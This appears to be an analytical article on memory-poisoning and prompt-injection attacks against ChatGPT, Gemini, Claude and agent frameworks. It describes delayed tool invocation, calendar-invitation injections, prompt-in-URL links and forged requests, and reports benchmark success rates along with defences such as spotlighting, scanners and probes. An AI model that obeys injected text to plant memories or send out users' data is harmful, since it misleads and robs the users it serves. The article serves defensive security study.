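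Tenable did most of this work on GPT-4o, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the report came out. The report's summary describes the vulnerabilities as present in GPT-5, but Tenable demonstrated only three of its four complete attacks on that model: a phishing link added to a summary, a leak that began with a blog comment, and an answer manipulated through a search result. It demonstrated the fourth, a planted memory, only on GPT-4o, which users could still choose at the time.

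A memory write would probably have worked on GPT-5 too, since the blog-comment attack also depended on ChatGPT obeying instructions passed on by SearchGPT. But Tenable didn't show those instructions making GPT-5 call the memory tool, and Rehberger had found in 2024 that ChatGPT can follow some instructions from a web page and still refuse that call.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Tenable says it worked with OpenAI to fix some of these problems, but its report doesn't specify which ones. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) does record a fix. ChatGPT accepted links that had a prompt in the address and submitted the prompt as soon as someone clicked. The prompt could include a request to save something to memory. Tenable reported this in April 2025. OpenAI said on 30 April that every user had the fix, but on 6 May Tenable found the problem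 was still there. In July OpenAI replied that it had added protection against automatic submission, based on the information the browser sends about where a request came from.

This restricts writes, because a click alone should no longer be enough to trigger one. But the user can still send the prompt herself, and someone who has just pressed one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found in 2026 has a reason to, because she wants the summary.

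OpenAI did more to stop data from leaving. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the company strengthened url_safe around August 2025. ChatGPT can now open a URL if OpenAI's web crawler has already found it or the user has typed it in, but not if ChatGPT has just composed it, as most leaks require. OpenAI acknowledges in its paper that an attacker can still spell out data with a set of existing URLs. Rehberger calls the change a significant improvement and notes that OpenAI makes no claim about prompt injection.

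OpenAI also introduced at least one rule about memory itself, barring its use in chats that use connected apps. Radware's *ZombieAgent* found that a shared file could still change memories, a flaw that OpenAI fixed in December 2025. The rule depends on which features a chat uses, not on how an attacker words a document, so it is much closer to the enforced control that Rehberger had looked for in 2024.

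All these attacks targeted ChatGPT's saved memories, and OpenAI has since built its main memory system around dreaming, the background process. We therefore can't use the old results to judge how easily content from a web page gets into ChatGPT's memory in October 2026. A background process might pick up more or less from web pages than the old tool did.

OpenAI's announcement of the new system doesn't settle this either. OpenAI evaluates memory by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays current, and it reports improvements on all three. None of these goals requires a memory to have come from the user. An assistant that recommended an Ostrel grinder to Ines in May would do well on the preference goal, because it would be following a stored preference.

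## Delayed invocation and other writes that seem to come from the user

Rehberger had looked in ChatGPT for an enforced limit on the tools an assistant can call after reading a stranger's text. Google already seemed to have one, which he came across in November 2023 while testing Bard, later renamed Gemini. Bard used tools called Extensions to connect to other services. According to his 2024 account, Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, an injection could make the assistant call several of them, including those for flights, hotels and YouTube, but not the Workspace Extension, which can open the user's email and documents.

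Rehberger concluded that Gemini withheld some tools during any turn in which untrusted content entered the conversation. (A turn is one user message and the assistant's response.) The restriction ended with the turn, but the email stayed in the conversation.

### Waiting for the next message

In delayed tool invocation, an injected instruction takes effect only when the user next replies, so that the resulting tool call seems to be the user's request. Rehberger put such an instruction in an email and wrote it to apply to any request the user made next. When the user had Gemini retrieve the email, Gemini called no forbidden tool. When the user then asked for something else, Gemini called the Workspace Extension, searched the user's files for a document about cats and printed its text in the chat.

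The demonstration only brought the user's own document into the user's own chat. Rehberger considered the impact limited because Google had already stopped images from carrying data out of Gemini. He warned that the impact would be high if Google added an Extension that could write. He reported the technique to Google that same November, and Google confirmed it was tracking the issue.

Google later added a memory feature to Gemini. In autumn 2024, Rehberger subscribed to Gemini Advanced, then the only version with the feature, and found that the existing restriction seemed to cover the memory tool too. He published a way around it on Embrace The Red in February 2025.

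In the first turn of that demonstration, the user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. The document begins with hidden instructions about how the summary should end, and the rest is harmless. Gemini writes an ordinary summary, then adds that it should save certain facts about the user if the user gives one of a few short replies. It ends by offering to say more about Einstein. Gemini hasn't tried to save anything yet, so the restriction has nothing to block.

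In the second turn, the user accepts the offer. Gemini calls the memory tool and records, among other things, that he is 102 years old and thinks the earth is flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini how old he was and confirmed that the memory worked. The condition also included a refusal, so turning down the offer was meant to trigger the write as well.

Rehberger's explanation is that Gemini mistakes the write for something the user has just requested. He observed only its behaviour, but the explanation fits what is in the model's context. The user did agree to something, and the condition is the nearest text that specifies what his answer should trigger. That condition now appears in Gemini's reply, so a model trained to distrust uploaded documents would encounter it again in a message labelled as its own. In the first section's notation, applied to one turn at a time, the second turn has a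 request q and no document d.

### Google's assessment

An attentive user could have caught this attack. The condition was in the visible text of the summary, and when Gemini saved the memories, it showed a clear notice with a link to the page that lists them. Rehberger compares the attack to phishing because the user has to keep talking. He expects hidden instructions to become harder to spot as replies get longer.

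Rehberger reported the memory attack in December 2024. Google classed it as an abuse-related risk and rated its likelihood and impact as low. The likelihood rating is defensible, because the attack works only if the user opens the document in Gemini, overlooks the condition and gives a matching reply. Rehberger thought that getting the reply was "probably not that difficult", which seems right when the assistant ends with a friendly question. But neither he nor Google published a measured success rate for conditional instructions like this.

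Google could accept Rehberger's point about the harm to an individual and still rate the impact as low, if the rating describes the risk across all its users. Both Google and Rehberger give too little weight to what the memory says, since a false statement about someone's medication could be dangerous, while a false age is a nuisance.

Google's ticket left open the possibility that the product team would fix the flaw. Rehberger promised to amend his post if he heard of an update, and the post records none. There is also no evidence that anyone used the attack on a real victim. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the attack as a hazard because researchers had shown it only in controlled tests. The entry's explanation is labeled as AI-generated, so it adds little authority.

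### A rule for the turn or for the whole context

The software resends the whole conversation with each message, so the Einstein document was still in the model's input in the second turn. Google's restriction applied only when the document first arrived. The obvious alternative is to restrict sensitive tools for as long as untrusted content remains in the context.

Suppose Ines reads the coffee article with Gemini, and Ostrel has arranged for the summary to end with an offer of brewing tips. The two rules would give the following results.

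| Turn | Attempted memory write | Rule tied to the turn | Rule tied to the whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ines asks for a summary of the article | "Prefers Ostrel grinders", if the article calls for an immediate save | Blocks it, because the article arrived in this turn | Blocks it, because the article is in the context |
| 2. She accepts the offer of brewing tips | "Prefers Ostrel grinders" | Allows it, because the only new text is hers | Blocks it, because the article is still in the context |
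| 3. She asks Gemini to remember that she drinks decaf | "Drinks decaf" | Allows it | Blocks it, although the request is her own |
| 4. She repeats the request in a new conversation | "Drinks decaf" | Allows it | Allows it, because the article is gone |

The wider rule stops the attack in the second turn but also blocks her own request in the third. People often talk to an assistant for an hour after showing it a document, and a product that couldn't remember anything from that hour would seem broken. Rehberger recommends that sensitive tools require the user's confirmation once untrusted data has entered the chat, so in the third turn the assistant would ask her instead of refusing. OpenAI took a blunter approach and barred memory from chats that use connected apps.

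The rule also has to cover text that the model derives from the article. If the software dropped the article to save space but kept the summary, the summary would still contain the condition in Gemini's words, and a program that checked only for the original file would miss it. Policies that copy labels from a source to its summary are meant to handle this.

A new conversation is safe in the table only because no false memory was saved earlier. If the Ostrel note had been saved in the second turn, it would appear in every later context as a fact about Ines, and a rule that checks for documents and web pages would not catch it.

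### Calendar invitations and the response from Google

Rehberger's technique was more than a year old when the Israeli researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used it for a much larger set of attacks. *Invitation Is All You Need* describes their attacks on Gemini on the web and on phones, and on the Google Assistant that runs on it. In their best-known demonstration, an attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events and then thanks it, Gemini opens the windows of the victim's apartment.

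Google had tried to prevent one tool from setting off another. A central model, the orchestrator, plans the work, and only it may start the specialised agents for the calendar, the home and so on. Each agent's context is private, and only its output goes back to the orchestrator. But the calendar agent's output includes event titles, so the instructions in them still reached the orchestrator, much as SearchGPT's answers carried instructions to ChatGPT. SafeBreach (2026), the security company where Yair works, says that Google's mitigations stopped an injection from activating an unrelated agent immediately. The team therefore borrowed Rehberger's delay.

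This is good evidence that a restriction tied to the turn fails for tools in general, but weaker evidence about memory. Nassi and colleagues list 14 attack scenarios, and the one for long-term memory is Rehberger's, which they credit to him and did not repeat. They add only a hypothetical memory entry telling Gemini always to recommend investing in a certain crowdfunding project.

They also scored each scenario for risk. The likelihood score averages six factors, such as the equipment and expertise an attacker needs, and the impact score is the worst of four kinds of harm. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, and the memory scenario was the only one they rated low. That rating is doubtful. They list the impact of false memories as negligible in their table, but in the text they describe the effect on the user's mental well-being as minor, and they use disinformation as the example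 when they define "minor". A minor impact would have made the risk medium on their matrix. They also scored the financial impact as negligible, but if a user lost a few hundred dollars by following the planted investment advice, that would be a moderate loss on their scale, and the risk would then be high.

The researchers rated the memory attack "very likely", while Google had rated its likelihood as low. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the researchers' score mostly measures how easy an attack is to mount with a laptop, some computing skill and the victim's email address. It doesn't include an estimate of how many people will attempt one.

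The researchers propose that Gemini should not update saved information after any tool has brought in external data. If that ban lasts for the rest of the conversation, it is the wider rule from the table. They also suggest running the conversation again without the external data and comparing the results. In Ines's case, the second run would save nothing when she accepts the brewing tips, and the difference would reveal the attack. The comparison would also raise an alarm whenever she asked Gemini to remember a date from an email, because that write depends on the email.

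The researchers also propose limiting how many tools Gemini can call in a single inference, but this would do little to stop a delayed write, which happens in a later inference when the memory tool may be the only one called. They estimate that the full set of defences would make the memory risk very low, but they did not test this. They assumed that an attacker would then need great expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation.

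Google responded much more energetically than it had to Rehberger. The researchers reported their findings in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop mitigations. Its statement, printed in the paper, calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video against the live product. The mitigations it lists are better detection of injected instructions, removal of suspicious links, and explicit user approval for risky operations involving Workspace data, interactions between applications, or control of devices. Google says it reran the original prompts with many variations to check the fixes, but it did not publish the results.

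A memory write isn't on that list, unless Google counts it as an interaction between applications. The other public descriptions don't list it either. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) illustrates the confirmation step with the deletion of calendar events and doesn't mention memory. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that a central policy engine now governs confirmations and the rules for chaining tools, so staff can change them through simple configuration updates. Adding the memory tool would presumably be easy. Google may have added it without an announcement, but its publications establish only that it asks for confirmation before some other actions.

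### Links that fill in the user's message

Delayed invocation gets a real reply from the user and attaches a false meaning to it. The "Summarize with AI" buttons described in Microsoft's 2026 report write the user's message instead. They use links with a prompt in the address, the same kind that Tenable tested on ChatGPT. Copilot and Claude also accept such links.

Microsoft's published examples typically pair a request to summarise a company's page with a request to remember the company. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store, including product features and selling points. One prompt promoted a site whose address was easy to confuse with that of a well-known site.

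A defence based on detecting untrusted content would stop the promotion in these links only by luck. The request to remember is in the user's own message, which both rules in the table treat as trusted. The same message usually makes the assistant read a web page, and once it has done so, both rules would block the write. If the assistant saved the memory before opening the page, or if the link didn't involve a page, neither rule would apply.

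The software can detect that the prompt came from a link and not from the keyboard, so it could treat the text as a website's words until the user edits or approves it. The user might also notice the prompt by hovering over the button, which reveals the full address, but few people read the end of a long web address before clicking for a summary.

Microsoft's count comes from email traffic, so it would have missed buttons that nobody emailed, and Microsoft gives no figure for clicks. It did show a saved entry in an assistant's memory after a click, using a fictional website. Its report opens with an invented story in which a finance chief signs a multi-year contract on the advice of a poisoned assistant. Microsoft also reports that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours previously reported in Copilot.

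Microsoft also warns that a harmless-looking promotional memory could help a different attacker. A company may only want an assistant to cite its site more often, but an assistant that has learned to treat the site as authoritative could also trust the site's comment section, where anyone can write. That would make it easier for an attacker to use the kind of comment that Tenable planted on its test blogs. Microsoft did not test this possibility.

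### Forged requests

A website can also write to memory without relying on the model to misread anything. Olejnik describes one such attack on Atlas, which LayerX, a browser security company, disclosed in October 2025. The malicious page can use the user's session because her browser automatically attaches proof of her login to the requests it sends to ChatGPT.

LayerX says this attack works in any browser. It considers Atlas users more exposed because they are logged in to ChatGPT by default, and because Atlas stopped only 6 of the 103 malicious web pages and phishing attacks in LayerX's test (about 6%), compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. These figures show how well each browser blocks malicious pages, and LayerX gives no success rate for the forged memory write itself. The planted memory is stored in the user's account, so it is active on any computer where she uses that account,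 at home or at work.

LayerX gives the example of a developer who asks ChatGPT for code. The tainted memory leads ChatGPT to add lines that fetch a program from an outside server. LayerX describes this as executing remote code, but the developer still has to use the script. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) quotes the company as saying that tainted memories could cause such effects "without tripping meaningful safeguards". In its own post, LayerX is more measured. It shows a warning that accompanied the script, though it considers the warning easy to miss, and concedes that ChatGPT may block some attempts.

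LayerX withheld the technical details so that attackers couldn't copy the method. That is normal practice, but it means outsiders can't check which request reached the memory store or why the server accepted it. LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI, but its post mentions no reply or fix. The claim is plausible, since forged requests are an old and well-understood web problem, but it rests on the account of one company that sells protection against such attacks.

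If LayerX is right, none of the restrictions on the model's tools would have helped, because the write involved no tool call and no text in the model's context. Web developers usually prevent forged requests by putting a secret value that other sites cannot read in their own pages and rejecting any request that lacks it. A confirmation box for memories would need the same protection. If the box existed only in ChatGPT's interface, and the server accepted writes without proof that the user had clicked it, a forged request would bypass the box.

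## How often poisoned memories are written and acted on

Most of the attacks described so far have no measured success rate. In 2026, several research teams ran such attacks hundreds or thousands of times on simulated assistants. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending partly on the model but also largely on how readily the product saves memories and what the user asks about later.

### Getting the note into the store

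Pulipaka and colleagues published the most detailed of these tests in May 2026. They assembled 700 pairs, each with a realistic document and a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, patents and code. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned what the assistant says (a behaviour goal), such as a false preference or belief. In the other 200, it concerned what the assistant does with its tools (an agent-action goal), such as where it uploads files.

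For each pair, the researchers added an attack to the document, gave the document to the assistant with an ordinary request, and checked the memory store. They counted a write only if a second model judged that the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

The same attack template was used for every document and every goal. It was developed over repeated rounds in which one language model proposed wordings and another criticised the failures. The optimised template planted 99.8% of behaviour goals on GPT-5.5, compared with 4.2% for a simpler attack that hid the goal in a fake user review.

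The table gives the write rates for the optimised template. In the "model saves" columns, the assistant's own model controls the memory tool, and in the others an external memory manager decides what to keep.

| Model | Behaviour goals, model saves | Behaviour goals, external manager | Agent-action goals, model saves | Agent-action goals, external manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
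| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out by saving only 13 of the 200 agent-action goals, and it often told the user why it didn't save the rest. Among the behaviour goals it didn't save, it openly refused 41.9%, compared with 4.1% for Gemini. An open refusal is more useful than a silent one because the user learns that the document contained a hidden instruction and can distrust the rest of it. But Sonnet still saved nearly two thirds of the false preferences and beliefs, and its responses showed no hesitation when it complied.

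These rates reflect both the model and the design of the product it runs in. The researchers rebuilt each vendor's set-up as closely as they could, including how it presents documents and describes the memory tool. When they ran GPT-5.5 in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, its write rate fell. Sonnet remained fairly resistant to agent-action goals even in more permissive set-ups, which the researchers suspect is due to its safety training.

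External managers saved fewer false memories for every model. To get past a manager, an attack must make the assistant repeat the attacker's content in its reply, and the manager must then select that content as worth keeping. Changing only the manager's model altered the overall write rate by a factor of 2.6. But a manager offers little protection when it lets through 82.5% of agent-action goals, as happened with DeepSeek.

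The Ostrel note would have been one of the easier ones to plant, since commercial manipulation ranked near the top of the behaviour goals. Invented personal attributes were the hardest to plant for every model when it controlled its own memory tool. The language of the document made little difference. With the same English template in 200 documents in 20 other languages, GPT-5.5 saved 99.5% of the goals and Sonnet saved 66.0%.

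### From a stored note to a changed answer

Pulipaka and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 400 of the goals to find out what happens after a false memory is stored. They put each false memory in a store with harmless ones and began a new conversation without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false memory, as Ines's question about grinders is to the Ostrel note. The other half were unrelated, like a question about her tax return. For agent-action goals, the assistant could use tools in a simulated OpenClaw environment.

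A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. It returned the false memory for 90% to 98% of related requests. It also returned it for 3% to 8% of unrelated requests for behaviour goals and 13% to 18% for agent actions.

The researchers then measured how often the assistant used a false memory that was already in its context. With related requests, behaviour goals influenced 42% (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek) of conversations, and agents carried out or attempted the planted action in 60% (Sonnet) to 89% (Gemini) of cases. With unrelated requests, the highest rates were 6% for behaviour goals and 17% for planted actions.

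The models that save poisoned memories most often aren't necessarily the ones that act on them most often. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every behaviour goal but was the least likely to use one. Sonnet saved the fewest, yet used 69% of those that were related to the request. Sonnet tends to spot a stranger's instructions in a document, but this helps it less once the false memory is saved, because the memory no longer looks like such an instruction. Similarly, data theft goals were among the hardest to plant, but models acted on them more than on any other kind of agent-action memory.

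The gap between related and unrelated requests also depends on the retrieval method. Many products rank memories by similarity to the request and always return a fixed number, however poor the match. With 40 to 60 memories stored and only five retrieved, this method still returned the agent-action memories for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests. The researchers attribute this to instructions about how to work being close in meaning to requests to an agent. When they loaded the whole store into the context every time, the models mostly did not act on memories unrelated to the request. The attack succeeded in at most 11% of those cases, counting failed writes as failures.

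### Multiplying the stages

Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives an estimate of how often a whole attack succeeds. For Sonnet with an external manager, agent-action goals and a related request, the result is:

5.5% written × 94% retrieved × 60% used ≈ 3%

In an appendix, Pulipaka and colleagues report coupled rates, measured by following the same attacks from beginning to end. Sonnet's rate for agent actions is 3.0% with related requests and 0.0% with unrelated ones. These rates agree with the calculation partly by luck. In the coupled test, Sonnet saved 3 of 100 memories, and the attack then succeeded with all three, so the calculation is 3% × 100% × 100%. Three successes in 100 are also compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 8%.

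The write rates in the coupled test also look like those for models that control their own memory tool. For example, GPT-5.5 saved 100% of the behaviour goals in the coupled test, while the external manager had saved 75.0%. Multiplying GPT-5.5's separate rates for the tool arrangement gives about 50% for behaviour goals with related requests, but the coupled rate is 58%. Multiplication is exact only if each rate is measured on the attacks that succeeded at the previous stage, and these rates came from different samples.

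The coupled test covered five models and left out DeepSeek. When the later request was related, 41.0% to 73.9% of behaviour attacks succeeded, depending on the model, as did 3.0% to 66.0% of attacks on agent actions. When the request was unrelated, at most 1.0% of behaviour attacks and 5.0% of action attacks succeeded on any model.

These figures assume that someone like Ines has given her assistant a document containing a well-optimised attack. The higher figures also assume that she later asks about the same subject. They therefore don't give her overall odds of acting on a false memory. Microsoft found companies trying to plant memories, but its count doesn't show what share of the documents people open contains an attack.

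### Why 24 out of 25 is not a success rate

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the vendors' own websites. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude, running Sonnet 4.6, each saved the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Claude's 96% rate here contradicts the table above, so it may not reflect how vulnerable Claude is in general.

The researchers drew these cases from attacks that had already succeeded in their simulation. A high success rate on the retest therefore shows that its results are similar to the simulation's, but very little about how often attacks succeed overall. Kimi's sample contained 13 behaviour goals and 12 agent actions. If Claude's sample had the same mix, 25 randomly selected attacks would have produced about 9 successes at the simulation's rates.

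The retest does answer a different objection, that the researchers' reconstructions of these products might be easier to fool than the real ones. Almost none of the attacks failed on the live websites, whereas many should have if the reconstructions were easier to fool. The retest can't show how many of the attacks that failed in the simulation would have worked on the real product.

### Two agents with the same model

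Dash and colleagues compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases that cover the four write channels. On average, across the attack types that applied to each agent, OpenClaw saved the false memory in 34.25% of cases and Hermes in 66.67%.

After each successful write, the researchers started a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent followed the memory. The two rates can be multiplied because they come from the same cases. The table shows how often each agent saved the memory, and how often it both saved and followed it.

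| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and followed | Hermes: saved | Hermes: saved and followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.25% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 36.8% |
| Instruction that waits for the user's reply | 67.89% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 70.5% |
| Repetition intended to survive compaction | 45.10% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 27.2% |
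| Invented record of an earlier task | 31.67% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 26.0% |
| Bad step in a workflow that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 36.0% |

The second row gives the success rate for delayed instructions, which was missing from the Gemini story. On OpenClaw, an instruction that waited for the user's agreement was almost four times as likely to produce a write as a direct one, which fits Rehberger's explanation of the Gemini attack. But OpenClaw rarely followed these memories, so the whole attack succeeded only slightly more often with delayed instructions than with direct ones (9.4% against 8.1%). On Hermes, delayed instructions kept a large advantage over the whole attack.

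The agents' designs explain much of the difference between them. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save and compacts its history sooner. It also puts its stored memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves its own only if it searches for them. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent remember useful things also make it easier to poison. They compared only two agents, which differ in several ways, so they can't tell how much each feature contributes.

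Using one model makes the comparison between agents fair, but the results may not hold for other models. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family, saved nothing when Pulipaka and colleagues tested it with 125 poisoned documents, although they used a different attack and set-up. MPBench also puts emails, Slack messages and web pages in a labelled block of text beside the user's request, with a note that the text is untrusted. A real agent would fetch that content with a tool and might receive no such warning, so its rates could well be higher.

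### A memory that waits for a sensitive topic

A false preference can take effect whenever its subject comes up, but a thief would prefer a memory that does nothing until the user reveals something valuable. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of attack on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends the user one email, and when the assistant reads it, an instruction enters long-term memory. When the user later discusses her finances, health, legal affairs, taxes or identity documents, the assistant emails her message to the attacker.

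The attacker has no direct access to the memory store or the user's messages, but is assumed to know the system prompt, the type of memory and the available tools. An automated search improves each email over up to 40 rounds. The researchers then test the best one on cases not used in the search. An attack succeeds only if all the personal information in the user's message reaches the attacker, so this benchmark measures all the stages together.

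The researchers tested four types of memory: a list of facts, Mem0, a searchable archive of past conversations, and as much recent history as fits in the context. With no memory defence, and with 100 harmless sessions between the email and the sensitive question, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80% of runs with Mem0, 85% with either the list or the archive, and 100% with recent history. When the assistant had no memory, the attack succeeded in 5% of runs. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

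The attack's success rate varied a lot with the content of the sessions in between, but it didn't decline steadily as their number grew. When the researchers shuffled the harmless sessions 20 times, the recent-history arrangement completely failed to resist the attack in 14 of the shuffles and did much better in the other six. The 100% figure therefore describes a particular set of histories, and the rate might be lower for other users.

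Attacks on GPT-5-mini followed a different pattern, with success rates ranging from 15% with the explicit list to 85% with Mem0. For GPT-5, the researchers reused the emails they had optimised for GPT-5-mini, because a new search would have cost too much. These emails succeeded in 70% of runs with the archive and in none with Mem0. The Mem0 result isn't good evidence that GPT-5 is safe with that system, because the researchers didn't search for emails that would work on GPT-5.

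The assistant in this benchmark sends email on its own. If a product showed the user each recipient before sending, she would have a chance to stop the theft, as the sceptic who argues for guarding the later action would expect. The results are therefore most worrying for agents that work unattended. Das and colleagues also tested several defences, and how well they worked depends on what the agent is allowed to do after reading untrusted text.

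### How a false memory can spread

Most of these tests check a single later session, but *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows an agent through many. The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack, and the longest has 60 task sessions. The attacker only adds text to one tool result in one session. Some sequences begin with ordinary conversations, 48 on average, so that any false memory sits among a realistic amount of other material.

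The benchmark distinguishes two ways a false memory can reach a later session. In persistence, the original entry survives in the store. In propagation, later writes put the attacker's content in new entries or add it to entries that were harmless before. For example, an agent that has learned to copy all invoices to an outside address may save a record of doing so after it handles the next one. That record also supports the practice, and it would remain if the first note were deleted.

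Tests with repeated sessions also need to define success. One measure is the share of sequences in which the attacker achieves their aim at least once after the planting session. Another is the share of all later tasks in which they achieve it. If an agent leaks one invoice in twenty tasks, the attack counts as a success on the first measure but has a success rate of only 5% on the second. A victim of theft may care most about the first measure, while someone whose assistant keeps recommending the same brand would care about the second.

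Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. All were susceptible, though to very different degrees, so switching to a more resistant system can reduce the risk. But optimising the attack for a particular system raised success by roughly 2% to 31%, so developers should expect attackers to adapt to whichever system they choose.

### Telling the model not to save

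The simplest defence is to instruct the model to be careful. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions, all with the model controlling the memory tool. The first added a short warning to the system prompt against saving memories based on external content. The second replaced that warning with a longer set of rules, which an automated search had repeatedly revised in response to failures. The third, spotlighting, left the system prompt unchanged, enclosed the document in markers that labelled it as untrusted, and added a reminder afterwards. The fourth combined spotlighting with the short warning.

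The researchers also repeated the search for an attack template with the defended prompt visible, so that the new attack could adapt to it. The table shows how many behaviour goals the assistants saved under the original attack and under the adapted one.

| Model | Short warning | Optimised rules | Spotlighting | Warning and spotlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
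| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The short warning stopped the attack completely on Gemini but had almost no effect on GPT-5.5. The optimised rules seemed close to a solution, but Kimi saved 64.6% of the goals once the attack was adapted. DeepSeek saved 25.2% according to the paper's table and 21.8% according to its text. Either figure is far above the 0.4% for the original attack.

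Even the low figures may understate how often attacks can succeed. The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the original, as with Sonnet under the short warning, so the search didn't find the best available attack. In a smaller test of spotlighting, the researchers also varied where the attack appeared in the document. Kimi saved 3% of the behaviour goals when the attack was at the end, and up to 61% when it was inside the document. GPT-5.5 never saved more than 8%, so spotlighting did protect at least one model that had been almost defenceless without it.

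The optimised rules allow a save only when the user explicitly asks for one in her own message, which amounts to a ban on inferred writes. An assistant that followed them would no longer save the fact that Ines is vegetarian unless she asked it to, although vendors built much of their assistants' memory to make such inferences. The tests barely measured this drawback. When the researchers directly asked the assistants to remember something, without any document, the assistants still made a save in at least 98.6% of cases under either version of the rules in the system prompt.

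### Looking for the attack in the document

Other defences try to detect the attack instead of changing the assistant's instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues had a separate model scan each document before the assistant read it and mark where the planted text began and ended, so the software could remove it. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents and none of the clean ones. It marked the attack's boundaries correctly about 96% to 98% of the time.

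The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect attacks from open models' activations, the numbers a model's layers produce as it reads a document. Training took only 125 documents. The best probe that used a single layer had an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen poisoned document as more likely to contain an attack than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on one model also worked moderately well on another (0.74 to 0.85) after the researchers aligned the two models' activations.

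A probe could run while the assistant reads, before the assistant saves any memory. But an outside company couldn't add one to ChatGPT or Claude, because a probe needs access to the model's internals.

Both results concern attacks that contain an instruction. The scanner was tested on 20 attack templates, including fake memory updates hidden in web code and familiar commands to ignore earlier instructions. The probes learned to distinguish documents with an inserted request to save something from documents without one. Neither test shows how the scanner or the probes would handle a false statement that contains no instruction.

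Dash and colleagues did include such statements when they tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.00% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 38.33% and wrongly flagged 0.33%. CommandSans caught 52.33% but flagged 45.00% of harmless inputs, and DataFilter caught only 23.00% while flagging more than half of harmless inputs.

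Because most documents are harmless, even a false-alarm rate of 1% can mean that most alarms are false. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, PromptArmor would raise about 15 false alarms for each attack it caught. These errors would be tolerable if a product silently declined to save memories from flagged documents, but there would be too many to show the user a warning each time.

### Why an ordinary fact gets through

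Dash and colleagues sorted their attacks by whether the text contained recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something. The detector PromptArmor caught 84.44% of the attacks with such signs and 42.50% of those without. The other detectors also caught fewer of the attacks without signs. Training PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for these from 18.34% to 46.66%, but its false alarms rose from 0.33% to 5.33%. Adapting PromptArmor brought no improvement.

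More training can't fully solve this, because the text may contain nothing to detect. A genuine IT department could publish the same sentence about re-entering login details as the attacker's network document, but with its own address. A detector that sees only the document can't determine who controls the address. Similarly, a claim that a certain grinder is the usual choice for small kitchens might be honest advice or an advertisement.

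Subtle attacks like these often fail because the text never asks the assistant to save anything. OpenClaw saved only 8.33% of the plausible false facts. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 20 wordings without any defence and found that explicit requests to save a memory succeeded more than 90% of the time on Kimi and GPT-5.4. Hints succeeded in at most 13.3% of attempts on those models and never on Claude Haiku 4.5. For an assistant that saves memories only when told to, a detector that looks for instructions therefore addresses much of the risk.

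Hermes saved 64.50% of the plausible facts because its policy is to keep whatever seems useful. When a product saves more without being asked, an attacker has less need for an explicit command to save something, so a detector has less to find. ChatGPT has moved in that direction with dreaming, but none of these benchmarks tested it, so its rate could be closer to OpenClaw's or to Hermes's.

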